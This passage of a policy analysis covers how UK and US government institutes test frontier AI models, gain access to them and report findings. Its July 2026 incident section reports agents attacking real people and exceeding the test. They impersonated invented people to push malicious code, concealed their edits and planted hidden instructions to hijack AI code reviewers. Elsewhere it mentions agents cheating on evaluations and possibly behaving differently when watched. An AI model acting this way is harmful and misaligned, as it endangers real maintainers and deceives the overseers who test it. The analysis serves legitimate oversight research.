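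Tests also become outdated quickly. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, said his team had expected it to last a lot longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Once every strong model gets full marks, a test can't distinguish between them. OpenAI had this problem with ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, on which Astra scored 100%. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39% (noze, *GPT-6 Astra*). The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training. In either case, the 100% score is weak evidence of how the model would do against recently patched software.

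Cheating can make a model look more skilled at a task than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. NIST's study of cheating on agent evaluations describes agents that looked up published solutions to hacking puzzles on the internet, and agents that crashed a server when the task was meant to test whether they could exploit a particular flaw. Cheating is also worrying because a model that takes an unintended route in a test may do the same in real use. Testers have to read the record of what a model did as well as its score, and those records are now so long that AISI has built software to help people follow them.

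Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so good behaviour in a test is only limited evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Even a well-designed test may be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour review before deploying its agents more widely inside the company, yet the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. It concludes that staged release, live monitoring and incident handling should become more central than pre-release testing. That is persuasive for risks that develop over long tasks, but less so for dangerous knowledge, which a test can reveal in minutes and nobody can take back after release.

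### The July 2026 incident

When the UK government published the Trends Report in December 2025, it said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, agents in one of AISI's tests targeted real people.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. They had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's rate is too high to dismiss as a freak event under those conditions.

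In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also planted hidden instructions meant to hijack any AI coding tools that reviewed its code. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent leaked its own account details so that other agents in the test could use them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

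AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the activity had already been going on for up to three days, and nobody had been watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on individuals being vigilant.

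The agents were trying to finish the task. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe they could not solve it within the rules, but in others they misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. The testers had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because they assumed that models trained to behave well would not need that instruction. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. When AISI later replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person.

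AISI blames much of what happened on its own choices. That is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, reported by Out-Law, that it was a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. AISI was also not the only evaluator with this problem. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during tests built by one of its partners. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

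Since July, AISI has required testers to justify internet access each time. It said it was building finer controls on what agents can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It also began an audit of past evaluations and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. The Zero Energy tests in November ran without internet access, consistent with the stricter approach to access. The router error in those tests shows that set-up mistakes are hard to eliminate, though this one only gave the models an easier start.

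The new caution may make a model look weaker than it would be in a criminal's hands, because a real attacker has the internet and the model is tested without it. Testers could build a realistic imitation of the internet inside the range, but that would take time and money, and it would still leave something out.

### How evaluators defend their tests

AISI's main reply to its critics is that it doesn't claim to measure the risk. It says the Trends Report is not a forecast and leaves out many of the factors that determine real harm. Thesis9 reports that AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". On this view, poor elicitation and small budgets can only make the score lower than the model's true ability. That is mostly right, provided testers have ruled out cheating and mistakes in the set-up that help the model.

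These tests show the least a model can do, which is enough for some decisions. A minister deciding whether hospitals need better defences can act on the fact that a model broke into a network 12 times out of 12. But an official deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know the most it can do, and none of these tests shows that. This is awkward for supporters of compulsory assessment, because a developer that had to prove its model safe couldn't do so with these tests alone. It would have to rely more on safeguards and monitoring that work even if the model is more capable than anyone has measured.

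Evaluators can also say that they use several methods because each has different faults. An exam, a laboratory study and an expert's attempt to break the safeguards are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any one result. Some of the work is also useful regardless of how well it measures risk. When testers find a jailbreak and the developer fixes it, criminals have one fewer to use, even if nobody can say how much harm it would have caused.

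### What would link test scores to real harm

The missing evidence is easiest to obtain for cyber attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders, because models may soon solve most tests on networks without them. Testers could run the same attack against no security team, a small one and a good one, and record how often the attack is detected in time. They should also test people working with models, because many attackers are likely to work this way for now. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker.

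Governments also need better records of real attacks. A report of an "AI-assisted" break-in would be far more informative if it recorded which model the attacker used, whether it was open-weight, which steps it performed and whether the attacker could have managed without it. Developers have much of this information in their logs, and victims have the rest. Officials could then check whether the attacks a range simulates become more common after a model that can solve it becomes widely available, and whether they increase more among organisations with weaknesses similar to those in the range. If high scores on a range repeatedly preceded these increases, the scores would deserve more weight in release decisions. If they didn't, AISI would have reason to suspect that its ranges were testing the wrong thing, or that defenders were using the same models to keep up.

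Testers could make their work more rigorous by writing down their predictions in advance. AISI can check its forecasts of cyber ability against the next model's score, and it repeatedly raised them during 2026, which suggests that the earlier ones were too low. A forecast of harm, such as the number of serious intrusions by AI agents in the following year, would be just as easy to check if governments collected the figures.

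Biological risk will be harder to measure because attacks are very rare, so researchers can't compare their results with a long record of real ones. They can run larger uplift studies with harmless organisms, follow novices from the first question to a finished experiment, and publish each group's success rate. Governments will have to decide how much help is too much from these stand-in experiments and from intelligence about who is trying to carry out an attack.

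## Whether voluntary cooperation gives governments access and leads to action

Governments need access to a model to test it, and their findings change little if the developer ignores them. Britain and the United States depend largely on developers' consent for both access and action. Companies have handed over many more unreleased models since late 2024 than in the first year after Bletchley, so there is now a reasonable record of access. It is much harder to find out what the testers' findings changed.

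### The promises of 2023

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. At Bletchley Park that November, a larger group of companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and did not specify when testers would get a model or how long they could keep it.

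Britain's institute began testing unreleased models within about three months. But in April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have allowed anything close to pre-deployment access. In May the Commons science committee said it was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. The committee had not itself established which developers had refused access to which models, so its report is better evidence that Parliament couldn't check whether companies had kept their promise of access than that any particular company had broken it.

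### Access since late 2024

Access improved that autumn. Posts by the AI Security Institute, together with company statements and press reports, give this record for some of the best-known models:

| Model | Launch | What government testers got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Joint British and American test before release |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Joint British and American test before release |
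| GPT-5 | August 2025 | AISI attacked the safeguards before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI tested a pre-release snapshot for unintended behaviour |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | AISI tested its hacking ability while Anthropic kept it from the public |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | AISI and the US government attacked the safeguards before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Nothing for AISI before release |
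| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | AISI tested it before release |

Some of this access was extensive. In 2025 Anthropic gave British and American testers prototype filters and unprotected versions of its models, and showed them how the filters scored each attack. An ordinary user sees only that the model refused, and has to guess which layer of protection caught the request.

There is less evidence about how much time AISI gets to test models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" in the weeks before launch. That total covers two governments, several private organisations and the company's own staff, so it does not show how many hours AISI spent. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, AISI tested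 GPT-6 Astra in the same week that the model was released. If AISI had only those few days, OpenAI would have had time to fix a filter in response, but hardly enough to retrain the model.

The table also covers only two companies. AISI's list of posts includes no test of an unreleased model from Meta or xAI, though both joined the Bletchley agreement. They may have allowed unannounced tests. The minister's figure of over 30 models tested doesn't show whether they did, because it doesn't separate models AISI tested before release from those it tested afterward, and there is no matching count of models AISI asked for and didn't get.

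### The dispute of September 2026

Mythos 5.1 launched on 1 September and was available only to approved partners, all of them American organisations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Jones reports that Anthropic had never before released a model without giving it to AISI first. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI did not have the model but pointed out that it had tested GPT-6 Astra.

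On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

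A government can reasonably want to patch its own networks first, but that is a weaker reason for keeping a model from a few dozen testers in an allied government, who are looking for weaknesses that would also threaten American users. Both governments had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its June launch, without any reported dispute over who went first.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its request. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to private lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The interruption is usually given as 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. AISI went without Mythos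 5.1 for longer, about 40 days from its launch.

A country that doesn't host the developers therefore needs goodwill from both the companies and the government that can give them orders. Britain also had an agreement with the American side. In April 2024 the British and American institutes undertook to test models jointly and share access to them, but that didn't prevent the September request. Hosting a developer's headquarters doesn't help much either. Butcher lists Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner, among the companies whose unreleased models AISI regained access to.

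The European Commission can legally compel access to models on the EU market, but this power might not have helped with Mythos 5.1 either, because Anthropic had supplied that model only to American organisations.

Britain regained its access in under three weeks without a law, faster than most court cases are resolved. But it did so by persuading an administration that could change its mind again.

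### Testing open-weight models without consent

No developer can withhold an open-weight model that it has already published, so testers can set it the same tasks as its closed competitors.

CAISI, as the American centre was then called, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the Chinese company Z.ai released it. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison, but it seemed to resist jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. This resistance matters less than it would in a closed model, because anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own hardware can bypass the safeguards altogether.

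British and American testers could run only a small selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, because of the way it was hosted. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The testers published their results on 23 July, before the weights were due. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its score on ExploitBench as 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards taking over its target. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which is running the attacker's own code on the target, while the strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

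On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

These results are mainly useful to defenders, who learn how long they have before an ability becomes available to anyone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers asked again until it agreed. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the models because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability.

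Governments can learn a lot about a model without anyone's permission, but usually only after the developer can no longer withdraw it. Moonshot's short wait between offering Kimi K3 as a service and publishing its weights was unusually helpful. A longer wait would have let testers run their full set of tests while Moonshot could still change its plans.

### The International Network

Smaller countries might gain more access to models by working together. The obvious body for this is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain and the United States. So far it has worked on how to test models, not on how to get access to them.

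In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, British, American and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In July 2025, members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or pose a cyber threat. The network has since published its members' points of agreement about evaluation and their unresolved questions. It met again in Seoul in July 2026.

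This work is necessary because, if two institutes get different scores for the same model, the developer can quote the more favourable one, and ministers can't tell whether a newer model is more dangerous or the testers changed a setting. But a common method doesn't give any institute access to a model. Britain coordinates the network, yet membership didn't protect it in September. Britain and the United States have found it easier to cooperate on a Chinese model, where neither has a company to protect, than on an American one.

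### What happened after the findings

The most visible result of voluntary cooperation is that developers fix flaws. AISI's work on GPT-5 led to more than a dozen fixes before launch. In 2025 American testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, and later found two security flaws in the released version. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. These are real gains, but they came where cooperation is easiest for a developer, because OpenAI could fix the flaws without giving up a launch or a customer.

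Claude Fable 5 is a harder case. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, after both governments and others had tested it for weeks without finding a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then got the model to give them information about carrying out a cyber attack. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all customers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards. Some users then complained that the model refused basic biology questions and routine coding tasks.

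Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If the government had no other evidence, it withdrew two models worldwide over help that attackers could get elsewhere, but it may have had more evidence and kept it secret.

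Either way, the episode doesn't fit the theory of voluntary assessment very well, because a private company made the key finding after launch and the government responded with an order. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick later said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. His use of "approve" is odd because the system has no licences.

Thirteen days after the order to Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of partners approved by the government. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, and the wider release followed in July. Officials cited security concerns, but they had published no worrying test result for GPT-5.6 and were still building their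 framework for testing. It's doubtful how voluntary OpenAI's consent was, since its main competitor's best models were switched off at the time.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 led to no visible action. It found that the model's safeguards didn't prevent attacks, but Moonshot then released the weights anyway, as TechInformed reports. The assessment also put the model well behind the frontier, which Moonshot could fairly have taken as reassurance. Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Z.ai has no known agreement with AISI or CAISI, and it is unknown whether CAISI's criticism of GLM-5.2 influenced the delay.

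It can be hard to tell whether a finding has led to an improvement. Newer Claude models behaved better when testers replayed the scenario from AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training may explain the change, or the newer models may be more aware of being tested, in which case they may be no safer outside a test.

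No developer in these cases publicly postponed a launch because state testers had advised it to. The testers may never have given such advice, or they may have given it privately. The public record supports only the conclusion that developers fix weaknesses when the repair takes little effort, and accept larger restrictions when a government with power over them asks.

### What would settle the question

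AISI and CAISI could supply most of the missing evidence by keeping simple records. For each frontier model, they could record the dates they requested and received it, whether they could switch off its safeguards, how many serious weaknesses they reported, and how many of those the developer fixed before launch. They could publish the totals some months later without describing any of the weaknesses.

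Suppose developers released 20 frontier models in a year. If AISI received 18 of them at least four weeks before launch, and developers fixed nine in ten of the serious weaknesses before release, it would be hard to justify compulsion by arguing that companies don't cooperate. If AISI received 11, all from two companies, voluntary access would be reaching mainly the developers that already take testing seriously. The missing models matter disproportionately, because a company has most reason to withhold a model when it expects a bad result.

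Europe will also provide a comparison, because the AI Office can now demand access to models on the EU market. Within a year or two, it should be clear whether its testers get more from the same developers than AISI gets by asking. If they get the same access, but later and with lawyers involved, the British approach will look better than it does now.

The most informative test would come if testers privately advised a company to hold back a model while a competitor was about to launch a similar one. If the company waited without a government order, despite the commercial cost, that would be the best evidence yet for the voluntary approach. If it launched anyway, ministers would have to decide whether advice was enough.

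## Who should do the assessing, and who should see the results

An ideal assessor of advanced AI would understand the models as well as their developers do and know as much about hackers and weapons programmes as an intelligence agency does. It would gain nothing from a model's release and have the legal power to act on its findings. No existing body has all these qualities, so governments must either do without some of them or divide the work among several bodies.

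### Five candidates

The developer has the most skill to assess its own system but loses money if the results are bad. Self-assessment can go badly wrong even under a regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that some of these employees had not told the regulator about problems they knew of.

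Outside auditors don't sell the product they assess, but they usually have an interest in keeping the developer as a client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rely entirely on the developers' own tests or on vendors the developers choose. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of the British and American testers, but the conflict of interest is real. The federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators.

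An experiment on factory pollution suggests that this could work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. AI audits would be harder to check this way, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, whereas an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions.

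A security agency knows which attacks work, but outsiders can't check its conclusions. A regulator can demand evidence, but specialists may not want to work there and developers will be less frank with it. A research institute can more easily recruit specialists and talk candidly with developers, but it can't compel anyone to do anything, and unless a statute protects it, the politicians who oversee it can quickly change its work.

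### The American centre in 2026

That happened to CAISI in 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director in April and left after four days, reportedly forced out, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the commerce secretary that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI.

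On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) also relays the *Journal*'s report, so all three accounts rely on the newspaper's unnamed sources.

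The pause was only partial. In July the centre published its joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and NIST is still taking comments on its draft practices for uplift studies. But in August the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) publicised Khanna's complaint that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. By 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

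Republicans also valued the public reports. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". If the reports persuade foreign customers that Chinese models are less secure, keeping the reports secret works against the administration's aim of American leadership.

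The centre's leadership and funding were no more secure. Fall resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the Commerce Department said the appointment had been temporary from the start, made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, the acting head, and expected to name a successor within weeks. The centre still had no permanent director in November. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for it for the 2026 financial year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law at $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

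In October the news site The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a White House official who said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the change necessary. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the new reporting line was informal, which makes it harder for outsiders to know who approves a finding.

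Supporters of the move say that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since independence with a budget of $10 million a year had given it little protection. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, though there is no public evidence that anyone has done so. The June order against Anthropic's models suggests that the White House may be as likely to treat a company harshly as leniently. Harsh or lenient treatment would be a problem if it depended on the company's standing with the president, and a tester who works for the White House is badly placed to object.

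### Separating the examiner from the judge

Executive Order 14409 concentrates power in the NSA in a similar way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, objects that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. If the benchmark overlooks an important kind of attack, for example, only the people who set the benchmark are in a position to notice.

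Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as research institutions that depend on federal support but that contractors manage. They are meant to build long relationships with the agencies that fund them and give those agencies objective technical advice. Liu's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money.

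The model for this is FedRAMP, the programme through which the federal government approves cloud services. Outside assessors examine a service, and government officials decide whether to authorise it. Cleared agencies would likewise make the final decision on AI models. Liu's version improves on FedRAMP in that AI companies would not hire their own assessors, whereas cloud companies generally do.

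The research centres are much less independent of the government. Another of Liu's candidates is the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, which the NSA sponsors. It could still catch technical errors, but it would be checking the work of the agency that pays for it. A centre with a different sponsor would be a better choice for contested cases.

Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This argument is more convincing about resources than about time. If an assessor needed ten days of the government's 30 days with a covered model, the government would lose a third of its testing time. If the assessment came before the 30 days began, the developer would have to ask for a ruling earlier or launch later. The assessor could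 avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark before any company submitted a model, and reviewing individual rulings only when they were close or disputed.

### What needs to stay secret

There are good reasons to keep some of this process secret. A detailed test of hacking ability is partly a guide to hacking, because it shows which techniques work against which defences. A test based on NSA intelligence may also reveal what the agency knows about foreign hackers, who would then change their methods. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train its model to score just below it and avoid the review.

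Companies prepare for published tests. In 2012 an American insurers' research institute began testing cars in crashes where only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for that rating. AI developers can overfit to a test in the same way.

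These arguments justify hiding the questions and the exact threshold, but the White House has hidden much more. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not release the document, the metrics or the date on which companies would start to use it. Disclosing the start date seems unlikely to help a hacker. CBS News (2026) found the framework still unpublished on 10 September.

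By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for information about the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports the allegation that the framework could conceal manipulation and corruption. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents. The refusal doesn't prove the allegation, but the government can't show it is false without releasing the documents.

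Congress has had similar trouble with the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Four members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process, according to Rep. Liccardo's office (*Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*). Their letter warned of a precedent for other developers, who can't know what to avoid if they don't know why the government restricted Anthropic's models.

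### Forms of partial disclosure

Officials could publish a good deal without revealing the test itself. In August a group of senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on limiting access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. Their letter asked for the public process and standards the government uses (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A developer probably needs at least that much information to plan a launch. Liu adds that NIST should publish criteria for the trusted partners that receive powerful models early. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a rule that a partner must, for example, maintain software that hospitals rely on, and a company that was left out could use the rule to challenge the decision.

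Testers can also publish their results without their methods. AISI reported how often the Astra models broke into its Zero Energy range and what each attempt cost, which was enough for the NCSC to warn businesses. If a result would reveal a weakness that attackers could use, testers can wait until the developer has fixed it. Waiting works less well when nobody knows how to fix the weakness, so officials would need a deadline for either publishing the result or explaining to an overseer why they hadn't.

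Another option is to publish half the questions and keep the rest secret. If the two halves are equally hard and a model scores 90% on the published half but 60% on the secret one, it has probably learned from the published questions, and the lower score is the better guide to its ability. Outside researchers could still check the published half for mistakes.

An agency can commit itself to a threshold while keeping it secret. It would put the test and the threshold in a file, adding some random characters so that nobody could guess the contents. It would then run the file through a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string, and publish the string before testing began. A judge or a congressional committee with access to the file could later run it through the same function. If the strings didn't match, officials must have changed the file, perhaps after seeing a favoured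 company's score. The independent assessor would still be useful, because this method doesn't stop officials from choosing a bad threshold in the first place.

Legislators fill some of the remaining gap through secret oversight. The intelligence committees in Congress and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already review classified work. Their members can question officials about a test but can't tell voters much about the answers. Few of them could judge a benchmark without expert staff.

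### Research and regulation in one body

In Britain the argument is about whether the same body should study models and enforce rules on their developers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has asked for a new regulator, which would let AISI remain a research institute.

Besides keeping developers frank, this division would stop AISI from judging its own advice. Suppose a company followed the guidance AISI published in October and its model still escaped. A regulator inside AISI would have to decide whether the company was at fault, and would have a reason not to blame the guidance.

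The EU put supervision and evaluation together in the AI Office because its law makes testing part of enforcement. If a separate institute did the testing, the Commission would depend on that institute's priorities and timetable, and a company could exploit any disagreement between the two. Having both in one office also means that the people who question a developer can understand the answers. But a company has to treat every technical conversation with the AI Office as possible evidence against it. The scientific panel gives the office some outside criticism, but it doesn't solve this problem.

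Either arrangement could work, and a small government with few specialists may have no choice but to combine the roles. Separating assessment from promotion is more important. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. After years of complaints that promotion had weakened regulation, Congress abolished it in 1974 and created a separate regulator. CAISI has a mandate to support American AI companies as well as test their models, and the AI Office also has staff who promote the technology in Europe. This could affect what each body chooses to test and announce, even if neither is corrupt.

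### Dependence on developers

An institute that relies on voluntary access to models can lose its independence without anyone giving it an order, because its staff need the next model and may soften a finding or choose a less awkward test. The public evidence on whether this has happened at AISI is mixed. The Cabinet Office's mild response when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 may have been ordinary diplomacy, but a regulator with a right to the model would have had less need to be diplomatic. AISI's unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra the same month suggests that fear of losing access had not silenced it.

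Staffing creates a different kind of dependence. Several of AISI's leaders came from AI companies, and its researchers could earn much more by joining one, which may tempt them to go easy on a future employer. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. AI testers may have the opposite incentive when looking for flaws, since breaking a company's safeguards is a good way to impress its security team. But they have less incentive to recommend delaying a launch, which few employers would admire.

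Governments could make testers wait a year before joining a developer whose models they had assessed, or bar them from testing a former employer's models. But only a few companies train frontier models, so a strict ban on testing a former employer's models would exclude many of the people who know most about them, and a waiting period would make a poorly paid job less attractive. Published rules would at least be fairer than what reportedly happened to Burns, whose past employer seems to have mattered though no standard had been stated.

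Better pay would reduce the temptation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department, which could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. That would help with hiring, but its researchers would still need developers' permission to test closed models. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, according to ABC News. A company may want a competent tester but also prefer one that can't compel it to do anything, so lawmakers should welcome more funding without treating the company's support as proof that the tester is strong enough.

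## How assessment is weighed against support for innovation

In the economic debate over AI assessment, one side argues that assessment slows development and drives it to countries with fewer requirements. The most influential proponent of this view is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026. He fears that federal rules would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The other side argues that people and businesses won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so a country that manages the risks will gain more from the technology. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put this argument at the front of its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for growth*.

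A month's delay for assessment may hold back innovation even if the trust it earns helps more, so the size of each effect matters more than whether it exists.

### The price of testing and the price of waiting

Testing a frontier model costs far less than training one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives an estimate of $41 million for the run that trained GPT-4. It also quotes a 2024 prediction that frontier runs would soon cost about $1 billion, and next-generation runs about $10 billion. By comparison, 300 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra at the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range would cost about $50,000, or 0.005% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The institute's yearly budget of £66 million is less than a tenth of the cost of such a run.

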